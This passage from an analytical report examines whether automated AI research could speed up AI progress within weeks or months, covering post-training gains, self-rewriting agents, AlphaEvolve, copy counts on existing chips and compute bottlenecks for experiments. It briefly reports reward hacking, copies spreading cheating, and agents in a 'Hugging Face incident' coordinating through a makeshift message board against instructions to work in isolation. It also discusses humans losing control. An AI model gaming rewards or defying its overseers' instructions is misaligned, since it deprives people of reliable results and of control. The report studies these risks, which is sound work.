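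|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 127 to 149 | 19 | 11 months |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 for both | 130 to 140.5 | 9 | 8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | 0.250 to 0.248 | 169.9 to 174.6 | 4 | 2 months |

In all three cases, improvements made after the main training run were enough to match the usual pace of progress, and in two cases progress was about twice that fast. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that capabilities stand still between main training runs.

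Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how AI companies struggled to scale up the main training run, then used reinforcement learning to train existing base models further. This approach produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

The releases show that a round of post-training can take two to four months, including testing and other launch work. It is less clear whether the gains run out. OpenAI gained 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and only 6.5 more from o1 to o3, which looks like diminishing returns. Anthropic's gains grew, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet scoring 2.9 points higher than its predecessor and 3.7 adding another 7.6.

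Reinforcement learning has practical limits. A model may get only one piece of feedback, success or failure, from a long attempt at a difficult problem, whereas it learns from every word in the main training run. Engineers also need a steady supply of tasks that a computer can score reliably. Jiqizhixin reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these training environments, and Kaplan warns that a mistake in even one reward can lead a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

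Some of o1's and o3's improvement comes from thinking longer before they answer. Once a model can make good use of extra thinking, an engineer can immediately let it think longer, with no further training. The extra computation is needed for every question, though. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the thinking time halves the number of copies that can work at once, so a company can't keep doubling it.

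Distillation can recover part of that computing power. Engineers have a large or slow model solve many problems, then train a smaller or faster one to give the same answers. The student is seldom better than its teacher, but using it frees chips that the company can use to let the next teacher think longer about harder problems. The two methods can build on each other for a while. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 owes some of its ability to distillation from a larger model, though he is inferring this from the curves.

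### An agent that rewrites its own tools

A language model does little by itself. Engineers surround it with ordinary software, called a scaffold, which gives it instructions, lets it run commands and passes the results back. A better scaffold can make the same model much more useful. An AI system that can write code can also work on its own scaffold.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how far a coding agent could improve by rewriting its own code. The first agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent studied the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the resulting agent on programming problems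 and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20% at the start. The model's weights never changed. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to attempt a problem several times, then have a model choose the best solution.

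Self-improvement contributed to the result. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, instead of letting improved agents take over, progress soon tapered off. Results were also worse when they discarded the archive and always built on the latest version, because one bad change could hold back all the later ones.

The gains carried over to other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the original scaffold, no better than its predecessor, but 59.5% in the evolved one. OpenAI's o3-mini improved less, from 23% to 33%. A company could therefore develop a better scaffold while its next model is training and use it as soon as training ends.

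Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a very plain agent, so an AI company that already has an excellent scaffold would see a smaller improvement. After two weeks, their agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that humans had designed, but still behind the best commercial ones. The researchers also expect the underlying model to limit how far the agent can improve. Humans had designed the search procedure, and the agents could not change it.

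Later systems have shortened the cycle. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, so an improvement can take effect within a single task. An agent can also keep notes on what worked and share them with other copies. Some forecasters expect companies to update a model's weights every day with the previous day's data. That would almost eliminate the wait between generations, but a mistake would also reach every copy within a day.

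### AlphaEvolve and the small closed loop

AI can also make the same models cheaper to train and run. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Engineers give it a description of a problem, a simple program that solves it and an automatic way to score alternatives. Gemini proposes changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve tests each version and builds on the best ones.

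Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to multiply large matrices, an operation central to Gemini. The new method sped up that code by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models, up to 32.5% faster. It reduced the time needed to improve such code from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

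Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, the kind of loop Good imagined, but the gain was tiny. The two percentages imply that the improved code took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. To make training twice as efficient, AI researchers would have to improve many parts of the system or find a better way to train models. But gains in different parts add up. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, AlphaEvolve's algorithms were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

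Counting only the days of automated search also leaves out much of the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting how the system scored solutions, because they often learned what they wanted only by seeing the system go wrong. As long as people do that work, a faster search shortens only part of the process. An AI that could choose the problem and notice a bad scoring rule could reduce months to days, but it would already be doing much of a researcher's job.

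### When a company would need a new base model

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the main training run matters most. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict an enormous body of text. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he considers better prediction the main source of surprising new capabilities.

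OpenAI's recent record somewhat supports his view. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. If OpenAI could get everything it wanted from post-training, it would have little reason to work so hard on its base models. However, Jiqizhixin reports that capability scores have not accelerated as much.

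Kaplan's strongest counterexample is GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base than o3 (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on the index, twelve points below o3. He concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but does not set a maximum. The two views are compatible, because GPT-4.5 shows that a good base is not enough, but with the same reinforcement learning as o3 it might have surpassed o3.

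The time available to act depends crucially on whether the base models that companies already have are good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could achieve this relatively efficiently. They argue that such a system could then most likely build even smarter AI without a better base model. They admit that nobody knows how much post-training depends on better base models, so their view is a judgement about an untested case.

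The table of past gains shows that OpenAI got the equivalent of 19 months of progress in 11 months from base models of about the same quality. If automated researchers could repeat that at ten times the speed, it would take them roughly five weeks. At three times the speed, it would take nearly four months.

This may be too fast. Teaching models to reason at length was a major discovery, and researchers can't count on making another like it. AI researchers would also still have to wait for chips and for long training tasks to finish. But it may also be too slow, since there is no evidence that o3 had reached the limit of what its base model allowed.

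Work on the next base model would continue in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues point out that if a company keeps discovering better training methods without using them, the improvements accumulate. The next main run could then use them all at once. At 10^26 operations, that run might take only three or four weeks. A company could start it while post-training was still improving the old model, so the two delays would partly overlap.

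The need for retraining therefore makes it unlikely that AI could go through many generations of improvement in a few weeks. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could make a year or two of progress in one to four months, which might be enough to reach a point of no return if the process started from a superhuman AI researcher. The estimate of at least 7 to 10 months is for the whole explosion, up to the limits of software, and humans could lose control long before it ends.

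Limits on main training runs would also not stop much of this progress. California and New York define frontier models partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. That postpones a better base model, but in about six weeks, a research effort running ten times faster could make an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3.

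## Running many copies on chips that already exist

To do research ten times as fast, a company needs many more researchers or much faster ones. It can't hire enough people quickly. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Top researchers are even scarcer. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that those behind today's biggest AI innovations might number only in the double digits.

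An AI researcher is a file of weights plus some ordinary software. The weights of Kimi K2.6, an open model from China, take up about 500 gigabytes, and a data centre can send them to another rack of chips in minutes. One set of weights on one rack can run hundreds or thousands of agents, each with its own task. In this debate, a "copy" usually means one of these agents.

The chips that trained the model or serve customers can run these copies at once, and each copy starts with everything the original has learned.

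### From chips to researchers

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The basic calculation is:

copies running at once = tokens the chips produce per second ÷ tokens one copy produces per second

Converting the number of copies into an equivalent number of human researchers then requires adjusting for how many hours each copy works and how much it gets done per hour.

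An illustrative fleet of 1,000 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, would have roughly a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one such rack, running Kimi K2.6, can write about 400,000 tokens a second if each request is short. Researchers work with long documents and large programs, all of which a model has to consult again for every token it writes. With sixteen times as much material per request, output falls about fortyfold, to 10,000 tokens a second per rack.

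1. The 1,000 racks together write 10 million tokens a second.
2. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, about 286,000 copies can run at once.
3. A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. The copies therefore put in as many hours as 1.2 million people.
4. Suppose a copy needs 300,000 tokens for work that takes a person one hour. At 35 tokens a second it takes about 2.4 hours, so the fleet does the work of roughly 500,000 full-time researchers.

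If the copies could manage with short documents, the same chips would do the work of 20 million. The result also depends on the copies being able to do all of a researcher's job, because an AI system that can't do some part of it won't get that part done by working longer.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* applied this method to OpenAI in autumn 2025. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models. It used this estimate and ChatGPT's usage figures to put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

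Epoch AI then considered two ways to convert tokens into workers. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But in tests by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make the output equal to that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

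A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives a much lower figure of about 100,000 workers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, about half of them to serve customers. That half is nearly twice the earlier figure for running models, so the same method would give about 13 million workers. Newer models may need more computing power to run, though, which would lower that number.

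These figures support the claim by Chan and colleagues that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. Their claim assumes that the AI reaches expert level at about the running cost of today's systems. The first superhuman AI researcher might cost far more to run, since models often do their best work only after thinking for a very long time. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for each task, Epoch AI's figure of 7 million would fall to 70,000, which is still about seven times the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

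The running cost would probably soon fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the chip capacity available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the AI population grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. Epoch AI's newer figure for the growth in chip capacity is 3.4-fold, which would raise the AI population's growth to 34-fold a year.

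If the stock of chips is fixed, only the tenfold fall in cost can increase the number of copies, and a company might prefer to use that gain to run smarter copies instead. But the first jump, from thousands of researchers to hundreds of thousands or millions, doesn't depend on more chips or lower costs.

### More copies or faster copies

The calculation treats a million copies as equal to 100,000 copies that each think ten times as fast, because both produce the same number of tokens. For research, the two are quite different. Ten copies can try ten ideas at once, but if a problem has ten steps and each depends on the one before, they will finish no sooner than one copy would. A copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes the ten steps in a tenth of the time, not counting any time spent waiting for experiments.

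Existing chips can more easily run many copies of an AI than run a few copies very fast. A rack of chips works most efficiently when it runs many copies together, because it can read the AI's weights from memory once and use them for all the copies. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a rack handling short requests, halving the number of copies doubles the speed of the rest, as long as at least about 870 remain. Below that number, reading the weights takes up most of the time, so removing more copies hardly speeds up the rest.

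The simulation in the section on compounding starts with AI systems that think 30 times as fast as people. If they used as many tokens per task as GPT-5, each would have to write roughly 800 to 8,000 tokens a second. Large numbers of copies could work at that speed only if models reached their answers in far fewer tokens or companies found faster ways to run them.

Economists use an exponent to describe the penalty for working in parallel. If a company multiplies its workforce by N, research speeds up by N raised to that exponent. An exponent of 1 means no penalty, and an exponent of 0 means extra researchers add nothing. The table applies this to a workforce a thousand times larger, roughly the increase from thousands of researchers to millions. The last column uses the earlier schedule, in which software efficiency initially grows sixfold a year and the pace of growth doubles each time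 efficiency has doubled five times.

| Exponent | 1,000 times as many researchers speed up research by | Time to make software 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 20 hours |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 26 days |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 15 weeks |
| 0.1 | 2 times | 13 months |

The choice of exponent can therefore turn weeks into months or months into more than a year.

For Forethought's simulation, Davidson and Houlden get the central value of 0.3 by starting with 0.6, to allow for duplicated work, and then halving it because they give thinking and computing power for experiments equal weight in research. Faster thinking doesn't duplicate work, so only the halving applies, and the exponent for thinking speed is 0.5. In their model, replacing each researcher with 30 copies makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while making each researcher think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as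 fast. Doing both gives the fifteenfold speed-up mentioned earlier.

The economist Phil Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent can hold for very large workforces. With a fixed exponent, a company could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. So the number of researchers who can be useful at any given moment is limited, and that limit rises only as people or AI systems find better ways to divide up the work.

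If the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or research speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate. Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply at first, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. For an explosion that lasts only a few months, the ceiling's height after that first jump may matter more than how fast it rises later. Nobody has measured that height. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find out when extra agents only repeat one another's work.

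### What large teams of agents have done

The most impressive result so far comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on it. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents reached the solution in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

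The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. On average, each agent wrote 41 tokens a second and sent a message only once every 20 minutes, so most of the work was solitary thinking. In an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, Patel (2026) compares the total to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. With Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, it would be closer to 2,000 years.

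The run also helps check the estimated number of copies. The 10,000 agents together produced about 410,000 tokens a second, around one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's whole output in 2025. The chips that produced that output could have run about five million such agents if the new model cost no more per token than GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra sells for five times as much as GPT-5 did. If the internal model also costs five times as much to run, the number falls to about a million.

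It is much harder to say how much the large team contributed to the result. Xu's *88 Hours Equal 4,000 Years of One Person's Thinking!*, a Chinese account of the interview, reports that Brown, although he works on systems of many agents, attributes at most 10% of the achievement to using many agents and most of the rest to a very strong general model. In his view, the main benefit of a team is that it avoids waiting years for a single agent to think everything through. A team is less efficient than one agent because no member has the whole problem in view.

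Brown says agents can divide up the work, check one another and form a hierarchy without outside help. They also repeat work and lose information when they communicate, so doubling the team doesn't double its speed. He admits there isn't yet much good science on teams of this size.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on the same problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, before making a breakthrough in August. Their year is hard to compare with the agents' 88 hours because the agents had a stronger model. OpenAI had also heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, so it had reason to think that a large effort would succeed. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

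The agents in the Hugging Face incident also organised themselves, although OpenAI had told them to work in isolation. They set up a makeshift message board and coordinated their actions through it. Companies may therefore have less trouble getting copies to cooperate than they would with a similar number of people. However, copies can cooperate just as well towards the wrong goal.

Smaller experiments show more clearly where teams of agents fail. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared five ways of organising agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams did much better than a single agent on work that could be split up, but on work with many dependent steps they often gained little and sometimes did worse. Better organisation can help when work can be split up. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes how the Chinese company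 Moonshot trained one agent to assign tasks to others, which cut the waiting time for an answer by more than three quarters.

AI research includes both parallel and sequential work. A thousand agents can look for faults in different parts of a program at the same time, but they can't interpret an experiment before it finishes, and the result often determines which experiment to run next. In mathematics, an agent can usually continue as soon as it has an idea. The proof is therefore strong evidence that thousands of agents can work together on one hard problem, but weaker evidence of how much they would speed up AI research.

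The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the penalty is far more severe than most models of an intelligence explosion assume. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help a company solve many problems faster but do much less to help it solve harder ones. He notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold.

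Those numbers are a poor measure of research speed, but if used as one, they imply an exponent of about 0.1, the bottom row of the table. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the number of experiments doesn't show whether researchers are choosing better ones. Many of the tokens probably also went to writing code that people would otherwise have written themselves. Even so, the numbers are a reason not to treat token use as a measure of progress.

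Brown's expectations fall between Naam's and the most dramatic forecasts. According to Xu, Brown doesn't think a hundredfold acceleration overnight is the most likely outcome. He would regard a threefold acceleration of AI progress as enormous, and thinks a 50% or tenfold acceleration is also possible. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, threefold progress overall means software improves about six times as fast, a little below their central estimate of eight.

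### Copies that make the same mistakes

A large team of people benefits from disagreement. Suppose twenty reviewers each have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a flaw in an experiment. If their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will notice it. If they all have the same blind spots, the chance could stay close to 10%, however many look.

Copies of one model are much closer to the second case. Trammell points out that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A million copies might all favour the same promising but mistaken idea, so when they check one another's work, their agreement is weak evidence that the work is right. Copies can also pick up bad habits from one another, including cheating.

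Companies can reduce the problem by giving copies different instructions, fine-tuning them differently, or mixing several models. Variety also helped the Darwin Gödel Machine, which did worse without its archive of earlier versions. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones. But if a company starts a million copies overnight, they will at first have nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

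### What it costs to take chips from customers

A company that runs AI researchers on its chips gives up what it could have earned by using them for something else. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes proof accounts for about $6.5 million of that, or a little over $7 an hour for each agent.

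A million agents working at the same rate would use about $180 million worth of tokens a day. That comes to about $7.4 billion over six weeks and $65 billion over a year, more than the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power in 2026. The lost revenue might be smaller, because large customers often get discounts. But Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to produce them, so a company would probably find buyers easily. Customers who lost access might also move to a competitor and stay there.

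That makes it hard to run a million researchers for years. But a company that expects to pull decisively ahead of its rivals within weeks could consider $7 billion a good investment.

It might not need to spend nearly that much. Because of the penalty for parallel work, each added copy speeds up research less than the one before. With an exponent of 0.3, a company that cuts its AI workforce from a million to 100,000 frees nine-tenths of the chips running it and still does research half as fast. At the end of 2025, about half of OpenAI's chips were already used for research and training. A company in that position could start hundreds of thousands of copies without taking any chips from its customers, but that would leave fewer chips for the copies' experiments.

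## Whether a shortage of compute for experiments slows the copies down

The need for compute to run experiments is the hardest technical objection to answer for a window of weeks. A million AI researchers could think of new training methods far faster than any company could test them. They could rarely tell whether a method works without training a model with it, which takes chips, and a company can't get many more of those within weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which adds only 15% in six weeks.

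In six weeks, OpenAI's 400,000-chip system in Abilene could do about 1.8 × 10^27 useful operations, enough for 18 training runs of 10^26 operations or 1,800 experiments of 10^24. Even if a million copies ran on other chips, there would be more than 500 copies for each of the smaller experiments. A human staff with the same system could run just as many experiments. The copies can therefore speed up research only by learning more from each experiment, using less compute per experiment, or finding improvements that need few chips.

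In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five AI researchers estimated that automation would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips. Their scenario assumed that the stock of chips would keep growing at its usual rate, so their estimates would presumably be lower if the stock were fixed.

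### Two formulas for combining thinking and experiments

Economists use a formula to turn research labour (L) and experiment compute (C) into a pace of progress (P). Suppose all three equal 1 at the start, and labour and compute have equal weight. The best-known formula, Cobb-Douglas, is then:

P = √(L × C)

If labour rises to 100 while compute stays at 1, the pace rises to √100, or 10. Extra labour always helps, but doubling it raises the pace by only 41%.

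If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, a better formula might be:

1/P = ½ × 1/L + ½ × 1/C

Here 1/P is the time a given amount of progress takes. At the start, half goes into thinking and half into experiments. A hundred times as much labour cuts the thinking time to a hundredth, but the experiments take as long as before. The total time falls from 1 to 0.505, so the pace P rises from 1 to 1.98. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the half spent on experiments, so no amount of labour can more than double the pace.

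The two formulas belong to the same family and differ only in the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0.5 for the other. For any elasticity σ below 1, the maximum pace with equal weights is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows how much the elasticity matters. Its last column assumes that software efficiency would otherwise grow sixfold each year, and that 1,000 times as much labour speeds this up by the amount in the third column.

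| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace | Time to make software 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 10 months |
| 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 32 | 19 weeks |
| 0.91 | 8 | 18 | about 1,000 | 11 weeks |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | none | 6 weeks |

In the lower rows, the pace could rise further as better software adds more labour. In the top rows, it could barely rise, and it would fall as ideas got harder to find. Duplicated work among the copies would lengthen every time except the first. So at an elasticity of 0.7 or less, a thousandfold gain would take at least nine months, however many copies a company ran.

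Erdil and Barnett's estimate of 0.7 came from data on American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, puts the usual range of economic estimates at about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about two, whereas automated research might change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers to a firm, but not the effect of its workers becoming smarter or thinking faster.

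Economists also tend to find elasticities closer to 1 over longer periods. One explanation is that firms need time to reorganise production around whatever they have in abundance, which fast-thinking AI might do in days or weeks. Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. He therefore expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, but he bases this on his judgement and conversations with researchers rather than measurement.

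The elasticity also affects whether progress can keep accelerating. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if it would also do so with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

If the elasticity is exactly 1, the returns to research (r) must be multiplied by labour's weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves labour a weight of one-third. This brings all the paper's estimates of r below 1, so the loop would fade.

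Both conclusions assume that the same chips can always run the same number of useful experiments. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that better algorithms might also increase that number over time. If doubling software efficiency doubled both the number of copies and the number of useful experiments, the two inputs would grow at the same rate and the elasticity would hardly matter. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments require less compute as software improves.

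### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected figures on staff, pay, training runs and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, 27 yearly observations in all. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily use one in place of the other, they should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee.

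They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a lack of chips. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

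The two estimates disagree because they measure the price of computing differently. Both use the same spending data, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on pay. One estimate uses the price of raw computing power, which was falling. If companies spent a larger share on computing as it got cheaper, they were probably using it to replace some of their researchers' work. The other estimate uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose even faster than pay because training runs grew so quickly. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on computing even as it became more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

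The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

Even the one ratio is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The higher estimate is also fragile, since it fell below 1, from 2.58 to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

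Both later worked on Cunningham's 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

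### Do good ideas work only at large scale?

Small experiments use little compute, so the copies could run enormous numbers of them. That helps only if ideas that work in small models also work in large ones, and if tests on small models don't miss the best ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found reason to worry about both. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all the ones they tested had together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

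Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether any improvement became more valuable with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the size of training run typical of notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

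If they are right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from two ideas whose benefit grew as companies bought more chips. Measurements of r would then count gains from larger training runs as the product of research, and those gains would stop if the runs stopped growing. The schedules for an explosion have the same weakness. When Ho and colleagues estimated that software becomes six times as efficient each year, they assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, and they left a direct test of that assumption for later work.

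Small experiments can also overstate or understate how useful an idea will be at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas may be useless until models are large enough. One researcher Forethought interviewed suggested that training on people's ratings of answers might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, no number of experiments on GPT-2 would have shown how valuable the method was.

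However, the evidence for this has a large gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10^17 operations and extrapolated the trend to more than 10^22. They did not test data improvements or reinforcement learning, and their study stops in 2023. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had risen over the past year without much growth in training compute, and judged that better data probably explained this more easily than scale did.

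Companies now have enough compute for experiments that were impossible when many of these ideas were new. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 operations as typical for a notable model of 2023. The Abilene system could do well over 100,000 runs of that size in six weeks. Researchers using it could easily have seen the transformer's advantage, though they might still miss an idea that only helps at 10^26 operations.

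Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found algorithms suited to ever larger runs because they expected to keep getting more chips. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for different algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Ways around the shortage

The best evidence is for gains that need few chips. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its own tools, without any training. Better data may matter even more. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study in which he and a Princeton student compared public training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Changes in the texts explained more of the progress in pretraining than changes in the designs did, and the texts improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text.

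Copies could do a lot of that sort of work, but they would still need chips to write the new text and to train models to test whether it helps. Epoch AI warns that improvements in data might depend on scale too, so these findings weaken the objection but don't remove it.

There is also good evidence that experiments of a given quality need less computing power over time. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. But this may not help if researchers need experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the largest training runs and the experiments equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run stays the same.

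Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments fell sharply over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress did not slow. This is a strong argument against the idea that progress rises and falls with that number. It doesn't rule out a weaker dependence, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, and some of the measured progress may have come from the larger training runs.

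The copies could also choose experiments better. Some of the interviewed researchers thought the benefit would be small, because results are noisy and people already choose well. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better judgement could make a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of its human researchers, and that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Nobody has shown how much an improvement of that size speeds up research.

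Fewer programming mistakes would help least with large experiments, where chips are scarcest. The only evidence here is the opinion of the interviewed researchers, who said that large experiments lose little time to bugs because engineers usually find them in smaller trial runs. One researcher expected a significant gain if AI could also prevent the subtler mistake of running an experiment that turns out to answer the wrong question.

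*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with the same total computing power as a leading AI company but fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress than the leading one should also expect a company with more and faster researchers to make much more.

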